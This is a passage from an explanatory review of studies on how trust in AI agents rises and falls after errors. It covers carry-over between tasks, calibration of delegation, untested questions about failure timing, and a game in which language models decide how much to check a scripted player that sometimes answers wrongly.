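If the students did the tasks in the order shown, their trust in the agent was back to its earlier level by the next task. Their trust may have recovered quickly, or they may have trusted the agent with some tasks and not with others. Pochampally and colleagues favour the second explanation. Either way, a low rating for one task does not show that a user has lost trust in the agent as a whole.

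### Expectations that carry over between tasks

Other evidence suggests that some trust does carry over. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 people did three kinds of task with what appeared to be the same AI system. The system was right 30 per cent of the time when it checked grammar, 60 per cent when it planned travel, and 90 per cent when it answered questions about images.

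Participants completed ten trials of each task, in varying orders. On every trial, they decided whether to answer themselves or let the system answer. They then saw the correct answer and the system's answer, and estimated from 0 to 100 how likely the system was to be right next time.

If a participant's estimate was 10 points higher at the end of one task, their first estimate for the next was about 3 points higher. In the shop example, suppose a bad report lowers the manager's trust in the agent's reports by 20 points. Her trust in its ability to write emails might then fall by about 6 points. If it fell from 0.64 to 0.58, she would never ask the agent for an email, even though it had not yet failed at writing one. The hot stove effect could therefore spread from one kind of task to another.

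A carry-over of this size is compatible with the results from Pochampally and colleagues. Trust was 0.80 points lower for the email than for the task before it, so carry-over at the same rate would lower trust in the next task by about 0.24 points. A study of 20 people could easily miss an effect that small.

Biswas and colleagues also come close to running the test of overreaction that the Bayesian account calls for. Before each task, participants said what they would believe if the system's next answer were right and if it were wrong. The researchers used these responses to calculate how much each later result should change a participant's estimate. The actual changes were about half as large, so people seem to react too little to results rather than too much. But this comparison combines successes and failures, so participants may still have given failures too much weight relative to successes.

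People who believed the system was more accurate were more likely to delegate to it, and people who were more confident in their own ability were less likely to. This supports the assumption that falling trust eventually reduces delegation. The likelihood of delegating rose gradually with believed accuracy, which does not support a fixed threshold such as 0.60. Participants saw the system's answer even when they answered themselves, so the hot stove effect could not arise.

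### The missing experiment on timing

None of these studies varies when a multi-step agent's outcome failures occur. So they cannot show whether an early outcome failure lowers trust more than a late one, whether it makes users more likely to stop, or how many successes it takes to restore their trust. The laboratory results on timing come from simpler tasks, and they conflict.

Biswas and colleagues' data could partly answer this question without a new experiment. In their image task, as in the ten-task example, a system that is right 90 per cent of the time makes one error in ten trials. The researchers placed the error at random, so about 72 of the 240 participants should have seen it on one of the first three trials and about 72 on one of the last three. Fixed-rate updating predicts lower final estimates among those who saw the error late, falling-rate updating predicts lower final estimates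 among those who saw it early, and the Beta model predicts no difference.

Such an analysis would still concern short tasks with immediate feedback. To study outcome-only users, researchers would have to plant errors in an agent's finished work at different times, record whether users notice them, and stay in contact with users who stop delegating. Otherwise they could mistake early failures that users never noticed for ones they forgave, and miss the users who left because of a failure.

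### When language models do the trusting

*Trust Between AI Agents* (Chen, June 2026) varied the timing of failures, but with language models instead of people doing the trusting. In its game, four players try to escape from a room by submitting a four-part password. Each player knows the puzzle for one part, and can pay a coin to check another player's puzzle. A player who submits a wrong password dies. If nobody submits a password, a random player dies.

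Three of the players were copies of the same language model. The fourth followed a script that set which games it would answer wrongly. Nobody told the models about these errors, so they had to infer them from conflicting answers or a failed password. In most conditions, the models carried a summary of earlier games into the next one.

Chen treats less checking as a sign of trust, although it is closer to what researchers who study people call reliance. When the fourth player was always right, Claude Opus 4.6 checked 1.33 puzzles per game, compared with 4.86 when it had no memory of earlier games. After a single error in the first game, it averaged 2.11 checks in the games that followed. The early error therefore had a lasting effect, but a good record afterwards still reduced checking.

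Two errors in a row led two of the models to aim a larger share of their checks at the fourth player's puzzle than two errors further apart did. The table gives this share, averaged over the games in which that player's answer was correct.

| Games with an error | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.123 | 0.240 |
| 1 | 0.246 | 0.247 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.527 | 0.573 |
| 1 and 5 | 0.368 | 0.237 |
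| 4 and 5 | 0.274 | 0.388 |

The models made almost the same number of checks whether the errors came in games 1 and 2 or in games 1 and 5, but the timing changed whom they checked. Chen suggests that two errors in a row are easier to summarise as "this player is unreliable" than two errors spaced apart. That explanation may depend on the written summaries the models carried between games, so it might not apply to people.

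Moving the second error from game 2 to game 5 makes it later as well as more isolated, so a tendency to give early events more weight could produce the same result. Errors in games 4 and 5 are also consecutive, but for Opus they seem to have a smaller effect than errors in games 1 and 5, partly because the average includes the three games before the error in game 4.

Chen's figures for the last three games avoid that problem, but the results differ between models. Opus directed 55 per cent of its checks at the fourth player after errors in games 1 and 2, and 39 per cent after errors in games 4 and 5. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro instead directed a larger share of their checks at that player after the later errors (92 per cent compared with 82 for GPT-5.1, and 43 compared with 21 for Gemini). The later errors left less time for trust to recover, which could explain the results for GPT-5.1 and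 Gemini but not the one for Opus. With only ten runs per condition, some of these differences could be due to chance.
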